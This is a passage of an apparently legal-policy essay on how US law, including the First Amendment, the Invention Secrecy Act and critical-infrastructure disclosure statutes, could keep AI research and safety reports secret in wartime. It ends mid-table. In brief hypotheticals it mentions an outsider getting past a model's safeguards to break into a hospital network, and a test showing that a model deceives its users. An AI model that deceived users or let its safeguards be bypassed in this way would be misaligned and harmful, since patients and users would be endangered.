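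Congress could try to avoid the test by punishing people only after they publish. Justice White warned that newspapers free to print the Pentagon Papers might still face prosecution for doing so, and the threat of prison silences most people about as well as an injunction does. Such a law would still single out speech by its subject, so a court would ask whether Congress had drawn it narrowly to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher defend licensing of model releases by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. The case would also help the government defend a secrecy statute. But the charity wanted to work directly with named terrorist groups, which is different from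 publishing a paper for anyone to read.

Another way to avoid the test is a licensing system, in which officials decide whether researchers may publish the work they submit. Courts accept some licensing of speech with strict safeguards, but the best-known attempt to license software failed because it lacked them.

### Source code, algorithms and weights

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. Officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to export the source code, his academic paper about it and his instructions in English. They dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing system violated the First Amendment.

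Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The majority found that cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer, but the majority answered that expression does not lose its protection just because it also has a practical function. Judge Nelson disagreed. He thought encryption code was mainly a tool, and that most people who obtain it want to protect their messages rather than discuss the code.

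The majority objected to the licensing system because officials had unlimited discretion over who could publish. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the deadline did not apply if they referred the case to the President, and no court could review a refusal. A new statute could fix all of these faults with published criteria, a short deadline that nobody can extend alone, and prompt review by a judge. The government also never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, but it would make that argument about AI research in a war over AI.

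The decision binds no court today because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999, after a majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). But as Mark and Scher note, another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, while letting judges consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

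Mark and Scher apply the same reasoning to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable code, argue about them and learn them in graduate courses. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights' purpose is to instruct a machine. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architectural design is expressive but whose elevator shafts are not.

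In part of their argument, Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and misread the Ninth Circuit as having refused to protect it. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle contained none and they had no evidence that cryptographers use it to express ideas. A developer that publishes weights could supply similar evidence about weights, since researchers study them to learn how models work and release them so that others can check their results. Mark and Scher's ranking is probably still correct. Most people who download weights want to run the model, so Judge Nelson's argument fits weights better than it fitted Snuffle.

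This ranking would make it harder for a government at war to keep AI research secret. Many developers already guard their weights closely, but a training method is much easier to leak because an engineer can sometimes explain it in a paragraph. The First Amendment also protects that paragraph more strongly than the weights. Plain-English safety findings should have the strongest protection, since the *Bernstein* majority thought the English instructions in that case were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than the code.

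### How a court might rule in a declared war

The government's best argument is that the Pentagon Papers case involved neither a declared war nor a statute authorizing the restraint, while a challenge to this law would involve both. White left room for a suitably limited statute, Brennan left room for restraints on the most urgent wartime secrets, and Douglas said nothing against Congress's war power. A judge who struck the law down would be overruling Congress and the President on a military question in which judges have little expertise. An enemy could also copy a published method within hours, and punishing the publisher would not undo that. In the *Progressive* case, a trial judge stopped an article that he thought might do no more than speed up another country's work on a hydrogen bomb.

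A publisher would respond that AI research rarely causes the kind of immediate harm described in *Near*. Unlike an enemy who learns a troopship's sailing date and can send a submarine, an enemy who learns a training method still needs chips, data and probably months of work, and may already know the method. Brennan wrote that the First Amendment tolerates no prior restraint of the press based on "surmise or conjecture". The publisher could also point out that in 1917, while considering the Espionage Act, Congress removed a clause that would have let the President ban publication of defense information in wartime. When Congress amended the Act in 1950, it added that nothing in the amendment authorized censorship. Congress may change its mind, but government lawyers would have to explain why this war requires a power that Congress refused during the First World War.

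The government's argument is stronger than the publisher's when publishing a specific detail would quickly cause harm, but weaker when the ban is general. The cases below assume a declared war and a narrowly written statute, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| What the government wants to stop | Its best argument | The publisher's best answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code for an attack on hospital software that nobody has fixed | An enemy could use it the same day | Hospitals need to know they are exposed | The ban stands until a fix is available, but hospitals may get a warning without the code |
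| Weights of a model that can produce such attacks | Nobody can recall the copies, and most users want a tool | Researchers study the weights, and similar models are available abroad | The ban probably stands if the government can prove what the model does |
| A new training method | It would help an enemy build better models | The enemy needs chips and time, and may already know it | A ban on one proven method might stand, but a ban on the whole subject fails |
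| A report that a widely used model failed a safety test, without technical details | It reveals a national weakness | The public relies on the model and needs to judge the risk | The ban fails |

A government can lose such a case and still get much of what it wants, because judges often bar publication while they consider the question. In 1971, temporary orders stopped the newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers for more than a week, and Brennan thought those orders were themselves unconstitutional. *The Progressive* had to wait for months. If a developer wins the right to publish a safety finding after six months, it may have already replaced the model in question.

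### A draft treaty that would ban the research itself

A born-secret statute would hide AI research from the public but let it continue. The draft agreement by Scher and Abecassis's group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop the most dangerous research altogether. A government at war would probably want to speed up its own research, so it would have little reason to adopt that goal. It might still copy the agreement's definitions and enforcement methods, which are more detailed than anything in Mark and Scher's paper.

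The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training dangerous models outside monitored data centers, or for evading the agreement's limits on computing power
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

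Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. An international body would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which countries could not fund, teach or publish. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, punish violations and give people a secure way to report a prohibited result they had found by accident. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors inside the riskiest organizations.

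Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They consider it necessary because better algorithms would otherwise offset limits on computing power, eventually making ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They cite the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons as a precedent, though they acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved. A treaty would not settle that question, because it cannot override the First Amendment. The international body could also redefine restricted research as conditions changed. That flexibility makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but an American judge might see the same open-ended discretion that the Ninth Circuit condemned in *Bernstein*.

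The draft does protect people who report violations. Countries could not punish them, and any contract that forbade them to speak would be void. Congress could add a similar clause to a secrecy statute, so an employee could tell an inspector about a dangerous project without breaking the law.

### What officials could enforce

Scarce materials have always reinforced nuclear secrecy, because a country with a leaked bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and few can produce either. AI research has no equally scarce ingredient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper on how governments could check compliance with the draft agreement, cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI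 chip. Eight cost about $250,000 in 2025, based on the draft agreement's price for sixteen. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need far more chips to test them at scale, and governments have a better chance of detecting that stage.

The knowledge is also widespread. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000. A broad born-secret statute would require the government to clear a large share of these people or move them to other work. It also would not bind researchers abroad. Chinese developers have published technical papers on DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, each with more than 150 named contributors. If one of these developers published a method that an American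 company had already discovered, Americans might be the only people forbidden to discuss it. Secrecy might still slow an enemy down, but the law would be hard to defend in court once the method was public.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce or check restrictions on research. He thinks governments could readily use whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed statements from several employees that no banned work is under way. The statements would cost little but would be useless against a skilled liar. Automated systems could also screen a company's code and its AI models' work for banned research, though someone would have to ensure the systems couldn't be fooled. Most methods of checking what AI chips are computing need much more development, and they don't work on chips that inspectors haven't found. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total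 effort to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls that figure speculative and is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban.

Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of this research before any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. With fewer human researchers, it would also have fewer potential whistleblowers, which would weaken one of his most promising methods. He notes that the authorities would have one advantage, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

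Review before publication would be much easier to enforce. Officials would know which companies and universities had to submit their papers, and most of them would comply. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Even if officials meant well, a born-secret statute would work best against researchers who publish under their own names, including the outside testers who now tell the public when a model is unsafe.

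## How a patent secrecy order would reach an AI developer

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already gives the government one way to silence private researchers outside the nuclear field. Officials can forbid inventors to disclose an invention, even if they developed it alone and with their own money. They can do this only once someone applies for a patent, so the Act would cover some AI training methods but very little safety information.

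A patent gives its owner the sole right to an invention for a limited time. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for another skilled person to make and use it, and the government publishes the description. Congress allowed secrecy orders as temporary measures in both world wars. Nestor notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) that the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and released the inventions, but Congress made the system permanent.

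### From application to order

Suppose a frontier developer finds a training method that produces the same model with a tenth of the computing power, and applies for a patent on March 1, 2027. (A provisional application, the short early version that many companies file to secure a date, would start the same process.)

The Patent Office screens every application except those for plants, according to IPWatchdog's *Export Control Issues in U.S. Patent Prosecution* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports an October 2025 court filing by two federal employees' unions, one of them for patent examiners. The unions said that 25 examiners do the screening alongside their other duties and spend little more than two minutes on each application. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner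 for Patents must show an application to the defense agencies if publication "might" be detrimental to national security, so the examiners don't have to conclude that it would be.

In the example, an examiner flags the training method on April 1 and sends it to the Pentagon. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) circulates it to the military services and defense agencies and returns a joint recommendation, as DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews* explains. The Energy Department and any other agency that the President designates as a defense agency can also review applications. In a war, the President could designate the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, giving the government's AI testers a say in which AI inventions stay secret.

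If an agency decides that disclosure "would" be detrimental, it notifies the Commissioner, who must issue the order. In 2025 the White House said the Patent Office assesses the danger. The unions replied that the office only refers applications to other agencies (Government Executive, 2025). For private inventions, the unions' account mostly matches the statute, so the developer would need to persuade the Pentagon rather than the Patent Office.

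The test is looser if the government has a property interest in the invention, as it may when a contractor develops something with federal money. The head of the interested agency then need only believe that disclosure "might" be detrimental. Before filing for a patent, a developer with defense contracts should therefore know which of its methods the government could claim a share in.

The Commissioner issues the order on June 1, 2027. Agencies have a reason to act within six months of filing, because after that an applicant who has received no order can usually file abroad without a license.

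### What the developer may no longer do

The Patent Office uses three types of order, which USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, part of its manual for examiners, sets out:

- Type I works like an export control. The developer can use and share the information fairly widely inside the United States, and can seek patents in 18 listed countries.
- Type II is for applicants with a Pentagon security agreement whose invention is classified or classifiable. They can share it with cleared people, as they would any other classified information.
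- Type III covers everything else and forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, though it often comes with a permit that relaxes the ban.

A developer without a Pentagon security agreement would probably get a Type III order if officials considered its method classifiable. The order would ban disclosing the invention in any form, so the developer couldn't describe it in a paper, a blog post or published code. Without a permit, the developer also couldn't explain the method to anyone who hadn't known of it before the order, including its own employees. An engineer hired in July 2027 might not be allowed to learn how the company trains its models. But the order wouldn't restrict use, so people who already knew the method could keep training models with it.

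The rules on earlier disclosures would be especially awkward for an AI company, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. The developer must warn any US citizen in the country who already knows about the invention. It must not tell foreign nationals that the order exists, but must send the Patent Office their names and addresses and the dates they learned of the invention. The company would therefore have to stop some of its own researchers from discussing their work, and could not tell them why.

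The order also covers any other patent application, including a competitor's, that contains a significant part of the same invention. But a competitor can publish the method if it discovered it independently, hasn't applied for a patent and doesn't know about the order. Disclosing the invention is a crime only if it is done willfully and with knowledge of the order, and the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The applicant can also lose the patent and any right to compensation. The fine would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the risk of prison would deter the employee deciding whether to publish.

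Filing abroad requires permission as well. The Patent Office will not forward an international application while an order is in force, and the application lapses if the order outlasts the deadline. The developer could ask to file in one of the 18 countries under a security agreement. According to DTSA, the NATO security agreement also authorizes automatic reciprocal orders, so a European ally's order on an AI invention could lead to an American one.

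The Patent Office's rules exclude from defense agency review any application for an invention made outside the United States. If the developer's London laboratory had invented the method, the Pentagon would not normally see the application.

### How long the order lasts

In peacetime the order expires after a year unless the requesting agency decides that the national interest still requires secrecy. The agency can renew the order every year without limit. The U.S. Code sets different rules for wartime and for a presidentially declared national emergency, and those rules apply to both new orders and those already in force.

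| What happens after June 1, 2027 | How long the order lasts | When the developer's order ends, if officials don't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The country stays at peace | One year, plus any renewals | June 1, 2028, or the same day in a later year |
| War begins on January 1, 2028, and hostilities end on March 1, 2030 | Until one year after hostilities end | March 1, 2031 |
| The President declares an emergency on January 1, 2028, and ends it on March 1, 2030 | Until six months after the emergency ends | September 1, 2030 |

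War therefore removes the yearly renewal decision, so nobody has to reconsider in 2030 whether a training method from 2027, which may be obsolete by then, is still worth hiding. The agency could presumably return to yearly renewals after the wartime extension ended.

Patent secrecy orders normally need yearly renewal, but the U.S. Code lifts that requirement while the United States is "at war". It doesn't mention a declaration by Congress, which last declared war in 1942. Government lawyers would probably argue that an undeclared war counts. They might not need to, since a national emergency also lifts the requirement, and a president can declare one without Congress. President Truman did so in 1950, during the Korean War, and secrecy orders stayed in force without yearly renewal until 1979.

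Presidents have declared many emergencies since, mostly to impose sanctions, and some have lasted for decades. Yet the Patent Office still treats secrecy orders as lasting one year at a time, probably because, under a 1976 law, an emergency activates only the statutory powers that the President names. A president who wanted AI secrecy orders to continue automatically could name the patent secrecy provision in the declaration.

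### Appeals and compensation

The developer can petition the Commissioner to cancel the order, perhaps by showing that others have already published the method. It can also ask for permission to tell particular people. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that the office forwards each petition to the defense agency, so the agency that wanted the order also decides whether to lift it. If the agency refuses, the developer has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Patent Office expects only about five petitions a year to cancel an order and 20 to disclose an invention or modify an order, probably because most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors.

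The procedure is also slow for a field in which methods become outdated within months. The USPTO says in *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) that it doesn't accept these petitions electronically, because they are sensitive and few, and that it keeps the files in a locked vault.

Once the Patent Office finds that it would grant the patent if not for the order, the developer can ask the defense agency for compensation. If they can't agree, the developer can sue while the order is still in force. It can also wait for the patent to issue and go straight to court. Nestor quotes a House committee that concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". Inventors have to prove what they lost on a product that secrecy may have kept off the market. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in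 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

American courts often reject software patents for covering abstract ideas. If an examiner rejected an AI developer's training method on that ground while the application was under a secrecy order, the developer would have to appeal to keep the application pending, but the Patent Office doesn't normally schedule such appeals until the order ends. Until then, the developer could be unable to disclose the method, obtain the patent or claim compensation.

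### How often the government uses the power

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's counts of secrecy orders through fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives a total for fiscal 2025 and the number of new orders on private inventors that year. The government does not appear to have released a count for fiscal 2026.

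| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | Not given | 18 |

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in fiscal 2024, but private inventors received none of them. The Navy sponsored 168 and the Air Force 113, so the increase mostly reflects military interest in inventions by the government and its contractors. Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders (11%) over the five years to 2024, but their share has varied widely. In fiscal 2018 they received 43 of 85, or about half, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The unions' court filing put the total at about 50 orders a year, which was roughly right in 2020 but far too low by 2024.

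Agencies rarely withdraw secrecy orders. They withdrew 81 in those five years, 40 of them in 2024. At that rate, yearly renewal does little to limit secrecy, even in peacetime.

None of the counts shows how many orders cover AI. The screeners use a secret list of sensitive technologies. The Federation obtained the 1971 edition through a FOIA request, and its entries range from chemical warfare agents to solar generators and inflatable boats. A 2009 edition is also public, but officials blacked out nearly everything except the names of 22 broad groups. None of the groups is named AI, but the hidden entries under "Computers" could include machine learning. The list has probably changed since, because AI has become far more important to the armed forces.

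A developer could still receive an order even if AI were not on the list. Screeners use the list as a guide, but the legal test is harm to national security, and the 1971 edition included a catch-all for weapons systems that would "bring about a unique result". Nestor proposes publishing at least a general version of the list so that inventors know when they are taking a risk. She notes that Britain, which shares secret patent applications with the United States, released its own 2008 list with few deletions.

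In 2012 the Patent Office asked for public comment on whether to use secrecy orders to withhold patents whose publication could harm economic security. The idea did not become law. If Congress revived it during a war, an AI method could qualify for secrecy simply because it was valuable.

### The cryptographers' orders of 1978

The government has used this power on academic computer science before. In April 1978, the Patent Office placed secrecy orders on two private encryption inventions at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai and his partners had designed the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler that would let ordinary people make private telephone calls.

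Both cases ended because of publicity, without a court ruling. Davida's university protested, and the government withdrew his order in June. Nicolai's group took its complaint to the press and waited until October for the same result. Truman's emergency was still in force when the orders arrived, so both could have lasted into 1979 without renewal. An agency can always withdraw an order early, and a frontier developer could attract much more publicity than Nicolai did, at least in peacetime. In a war, the same publicity might bring accusations that the company was helping the enemy.

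The NSA's director acknowledged in 1979 that the patent application had led to the secrecy order. Nestor quotes him as saying that if the inventor had published in academic journals, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order". The NSA therefore had no comparable way to stop academics who published their work without applying for a patent.

The NSA turned to persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, convened a study group on cryptography research with the agency's support. The next year the group recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers submitted papers, but the arrangement had no legal force and faded as the field grew.

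A wartime government might well prefer this method for AI research. Officials would not need a new statute or a patent application, and no yearly count would record how many papers they had asked authors to change. The largest developers already let CAISI examine their models before release, so they could easily start sending it their papers too. An author could legally refuse, but a company that depends on federal contracts might not let its researchers do so.

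### Whether the orders are constitutional

Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors are constitutionally doubtful because they are prior restraints. The government lost the Pentagon Papers case even though the documents were its own. She asks how it could then justify suppressing information that a private person created and that appears in one of more than half a million patent applications a year.

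She also explains why courts have hardly considered the question. The Damnjanovics raised the First Amendment in their lawsuit, but the Air Force had already lifted the order, and the judge held that they could no longer challenge it because the injury was in the past. Inventors who sue while an order is in force may lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court. Hansen tells inventors that they cannot ask a court to lift an order. Nestor thinks a constitutional challenge to an active order is possible, though unlikely to get a hearing.

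One of Nestor's supporting cases is weaker than she suggests. An inventor named Farag wanted a secrecy order on his own uranium-enrichment process and sued when the government refused. The judge ruled that Farag couldn't sue because the danger from someone reading the application was "too remote and generalized." Nestor takes this to cast doubt on all secrecy orders, but the judge was deciding whether Farag had a personal stake in the case, not whether officials could restrict an invention they considered dangerous.

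Nestor concedes that some threats justify a restraint, and that the Act as a whole may therefore be constitutional. The government could build its best reply on that concession. Congress expressly authorized these orders, while several justices in the Pentagon Papers case found no such authorization. A defense agency has to examine each invention, and the law offers compensation. The inventor also chose to ask the government for a valuable monopoly and could have avoided the risk by not applying.

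That reply would probably defeat an attack on the whole Act, especially in wartime, but it is weaker in an individual case. The ban covers the invention in every form, and inventors remain bound by it even if they withdraw their applications. The criteria are secret, renewals have no limit, and the statute provides for appeal only to the Secretary of Commerce. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* objected to similar features in the licensing of encryption software. A frontier developer would also be a better challenger than the lone inventors who have sued so far, because it could afford a long case in closed court while the order was still in force. In 1958, a federal appeals court accepted that judges could hold a secret trial over compensation if it posed no serious risk of revealing military secrets.

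Nestor also criticizes the Act as partly obsolete. Since 2013, American patent law has given inventors more freedom to disclose an invention anywhere in the world and still apply for a patent within a year. Once the invention is public, a secrecy order achieves little. She acknowledges the main objection, that many other countries are stricter, so companies that want foreign patents usually file before they publish. Most AI developers that seek patents would be among them.

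But a company can also file first and publish soon afterwards, since the Act doesn't forbid disclosure until an order arrives. Google applied for a patent on the transformer in May 2017 and published the paper describing it in June, long before a defense agency would normally have finished a review. This gap between filing and an order is older than the 2013 change and more useful to AI researchers, because filing before publishing preserves their claim to foreign patents. In a war, officials could narrow the gap by screening AI applications within days.

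### Methods and reports that never enter the system

The Act doesn't require anyone to apply for a patent. If a developer keeps a training method as a trade secret, the Patent Office never sees it and no agency can place an order on it. Nestor observes that inventors often need patents because they have to reveal an idea to sell it. But a frontier developer sells answers from its model, and customers don't need to know how the company trained it.

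A secrecy order would be a poor tool for controlling the most valuable AI methods, since their owners already have commercial reasons to keep them secret. It would mainly affect companies that had intended to make an invention public. In wartime, developers could also stop filing patent applications to avoid an order, and the public would lose the descriptions that patents would eventually have provided.

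Safety reports are even further from the Act's reach. A patent covers a new and useful process, machine, product or material. A finding that a model can attack hospital networks, or that a safeguard failed for a week, is none of these. The developer doesn't apply for patents on such findings, so no secrecy order can arise from them.

A secrecy order could restrict some safety disclosures when the safety work is itself an invention. Suppose a developer applies to patent a tool that searches hospital software for weaknesses, or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. An order on that application would forbid the developer to reveal material information about the invention elsewhere, including in a safety framework that state law requires it to publish. The developer could still report that it uses a filter and how often the filter fails, as long as those facts did not reveal how the filter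 works. A developer that wants outsiders to check its safety methods in detail should publish them before it applies for a patent, or not apply at all.

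## How critical-infrastructure law keeps AI reports out of public records

Infrastructure-security laws can cover many of the safety reports that patent secrecy orders don't. Under these laws, a developer can still publish its own report, but officials who receive a copy generally can't release it.

Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health, such as power grids, hospitals and payment networks. Private companies own most of it. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the government wanted those companies to describe their weak points, but the companies worried about who else would read the descriptions. Congress responded with the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. The Congressional Research Service (2003) records that the President had proposed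 exempting information on vulnerabilities to terrorism, including those in infrastructure, from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A congressional committee widened the exemption to a broad new category of information and added some of the protections that industry wanted.

### What the 2002 Act protects

The Act covers information that is not customarily public and that relates to the security of critical infrastructure or the systems it depends on. The information might describe an attack, a test that found weaknesses, or a past failure and its repair.

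Under the U.S. Code (2024), the Act protects a developer's information only if the developer marks it with a statement that the submission is voluntary and that the developer expects the Act's protection. The developer must also send the information to Homeland Security, the only agency the Act covers. A report sent only to CAISI does not qualify, so the Commerce Department would need another ground for withholding it.

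The U.S. Code defines "voluntary" in a way that favors companies. A submission is voluntary if Homeland Security did not use its own legal power to compel it, even if someone else required it. A developer that must report an incident to a state, or that the Commerce Department has ordered to hand over test results, could therefore give Homeland Security a copy, and that copy would count as voluntary. But the definition excludes information that a company submits as a basis for a licensing decision or during regulatory proceedings. If Congress put Homeland Security in charge of licensing frontier models, the Act would not cover what developers submitted to get a license.

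Once a report qualifies, the U.S. Code restricts what everyone except the developer can do with it:

- Federal agencies can't release it under FOIA or reveal who sent it, and can use it only for infrastructure security or criminal cases.
- A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and mandatory dismissal.
- State and local officials who receive it can't release it under a state records law, or in any other way without the developer's written consent.
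- Nobody can use it "directly" in a civil lawsuit without that consent, provided the developer submitted it in good faith.

Congress and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office can still obtain the report, so legislators may be able to read it even though the public can't. The government can also warn the public about a threat if it protects the source and any proprietary details. Hospitals might then learn that attackers were exploiting a flaw without learning which AI model had found it.

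For the public, the most important limit on this secrecy is a clause that preserves the right of a state, another agency or any third party to obtain the same facts independently and use them as the law allows. A reporter can publish what a hospital employee says about the attack. An injured patient can't show a jury the developer's submission but can demand the server logs behind it. In 2012 Congress added that a federal employee may disclose independently obtained information under the whistleblower law. An employee who knows of the danger only from the protected report appears to have much weaker protection.

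### Why agencies wanted more laws like it

For years agencies had another way to withhold unclassified security records. FOIA's Exemption 2 covers records about an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices", and from 1981 the D.C. Circuit let agencies also use it for records that might help someone break the law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, who lived near a Navy ammunition depot in Washington State, had asked for maps showing how far an explosion there would reach, and the Navy refused for security reasons. Eight of the nine justices ruled that the exemption covers only matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, suggested that the government could classify sensitive records, rely on other exemptions or ask Congress for help.

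After *Milner*, agencies needed a different legal basis for withholding unclassified security information, and the most dependable was a statute that triggered Exemption 3. Within ten months the Pentagon had one, section 130e of Title 10, which lets the Secretary of Defense withhold unclassified information that would reveal weaknesses in infrastructure owned or operated by or for the department. It specifically mentions explosives safety, the subject of Milner's request. The Secretary or a delegate must find in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy, a weighing that the 2002 Act does not require.

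The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", which include software flaws and methods of attack, and "defensive measures" against them. If a company shares either with the federal government under the Act, agencies must withhold them "without discretion". An official who thinks the public should know about a flaw therefore can't release the company's indicator in response to a FOIA request, though the official might be able to if only Exemption 4 applied. The Act also protects indicators that a company shares with a state, even if no federal official has seen them. Regulators can use indicators to help write cybersecurity rules, but not to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

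A third law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, extends this secrecy to mandatory reports. Covered companies will have to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. If a company does not report, CISA can request information and then issue a subpoena. The company's answer to the initial request gets the same protection as a report. The reports are exempt from FOIA and all state records laws. Courts can't admit them as evidence, but the other side can still obtain logs and emails that the company would have kept anyway. CISA must quickly pass on useful warnings and remove the victim's name from anything it tells the public.

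The reporting duty has not started. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, notes that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organizations can report voluntarily and ask for protection under the 2002 Act.

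### Data centers, models and software flaws

The 2002 Act easily covers a data center that runs hospital records or bank payments, because other infrastructure stops when it stops. The case is weaker for a data center that only trains models, since its failure might delay a product without endangering anyone. In a war, officials would probably argue that a center training models for the armed forces is vital, and a judge would probably agree. If the center worked on the Pentagon's behalf, the Pentagon could also use its own exemption to withhold information about weaknesses found there.

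Whether a model counts as a "protected system" under the 2002 Act depends partly on who uses it. The definition includes software that directly or indirectly affects the viability of an infrastructure facility, so a model that helps to run a power grid would qualify, but a chatbot that writes essays would not. A developer could cite the definition's later reference to "any" computer system or program, but reading that phrase without the link to infrastructure would cover every computer in the country.

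A report about a model can qualify even if the model is not critical infrastructure. A finding that a model can break into hospital networks reveals something about the hospitals' security, so the developer has a good claim to protection under the 2002 Act. The claim is even stronger for an unrepaired flaw that a model discovers in hospital software, which the 2015 Act also covers. Under either law, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model found the flaw.

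| Information in the developer's report | 2002 Act | 2015 Act | 2022 law, once its rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired flaw in hospital software | Yes | Yes | Only if it leads to a reportable incident |
| A test showing that a model can attack hospital networks | Probably | The attack methods, but probably not the overall result | No |
| Theft of model weights by hackers | Probably, if infrastructure relies on the model | The hackers' methods | Probably, if the rule covers the developer |
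| A test showing that a model deceives its users | Usually no | No | No |

The 2015 Act applies less clearly to attacks on AI that don't breach ordinary computer security. In distillation, for example, a rival can train its own model on the answers of a developer's model without breaking into anything. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share information on cyber threats, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that he would still like Congress to add distillation attacks. Broader definitions would help developers warn each other, but they would also exempt more information about AI from public records requests.

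### One report, three routes

Suppose that in March 2027 an outsider gets past the safeguards on a developer's model and uses it to break into a hospital network through a previously unknown software flaw. The developer writes a report explaining what happened, why the safeguards failed and how the flaw works. Suppose also that the 2022 law's rule is not yet in force.

If no state law requires a report, the developer might send one voluntarily to Homeland Security, with the required marking. A reporter who files a FOIA request won't get the report or the developer's name. Federal officials can warn other hospitals and give a copy to a state health department, which can't release it either. The reporter would have to rely on the developer, the hospital or someone else with direct knowledge. If the attackers took patient records, the hospital would have to tell the patients, though it may not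 know that a model was involved.

If a state law requires the developer to report such critical safety incidents, and the developer reports only to the state, the 2002 Act does not apply. The state's records law and any confidentiality clause in its AI law determine what the public can see. The developer could still argue that it had shared the technical details under the 2015 Act, so the state must withhold them. The state could reply that the developer was obeying a state mandate, not using a federal sharing program. Even if the developer won that argument, the protection should cover only the description of the flaw and perhaps the method used to defeat the safeguard. The date of the attack, the harm to patients and the developer's response are not threat indicators.

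The text of the 2002 Act gives little support to a developer that sends its report to both governments in the hope that federal protection will cover the state's copy, because the state obtained that copy independently. A California appeals court rejected a similar attempt in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009). The county had submitted its digital map data to Homeland Security, obtained protected status for it and then refused to give it to a group that requested it under state law. The court ruled that the Act's ban on disclosure binds governments that receive protected information, not the county that submitted it. A state holding a report received directly from a developer is in a slightly different position, but the clause on independently obtained information should lead to the same result.

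| Where the developer sends the report | Federal copy | State copy | What the public can still get |
|---|---|---|---|
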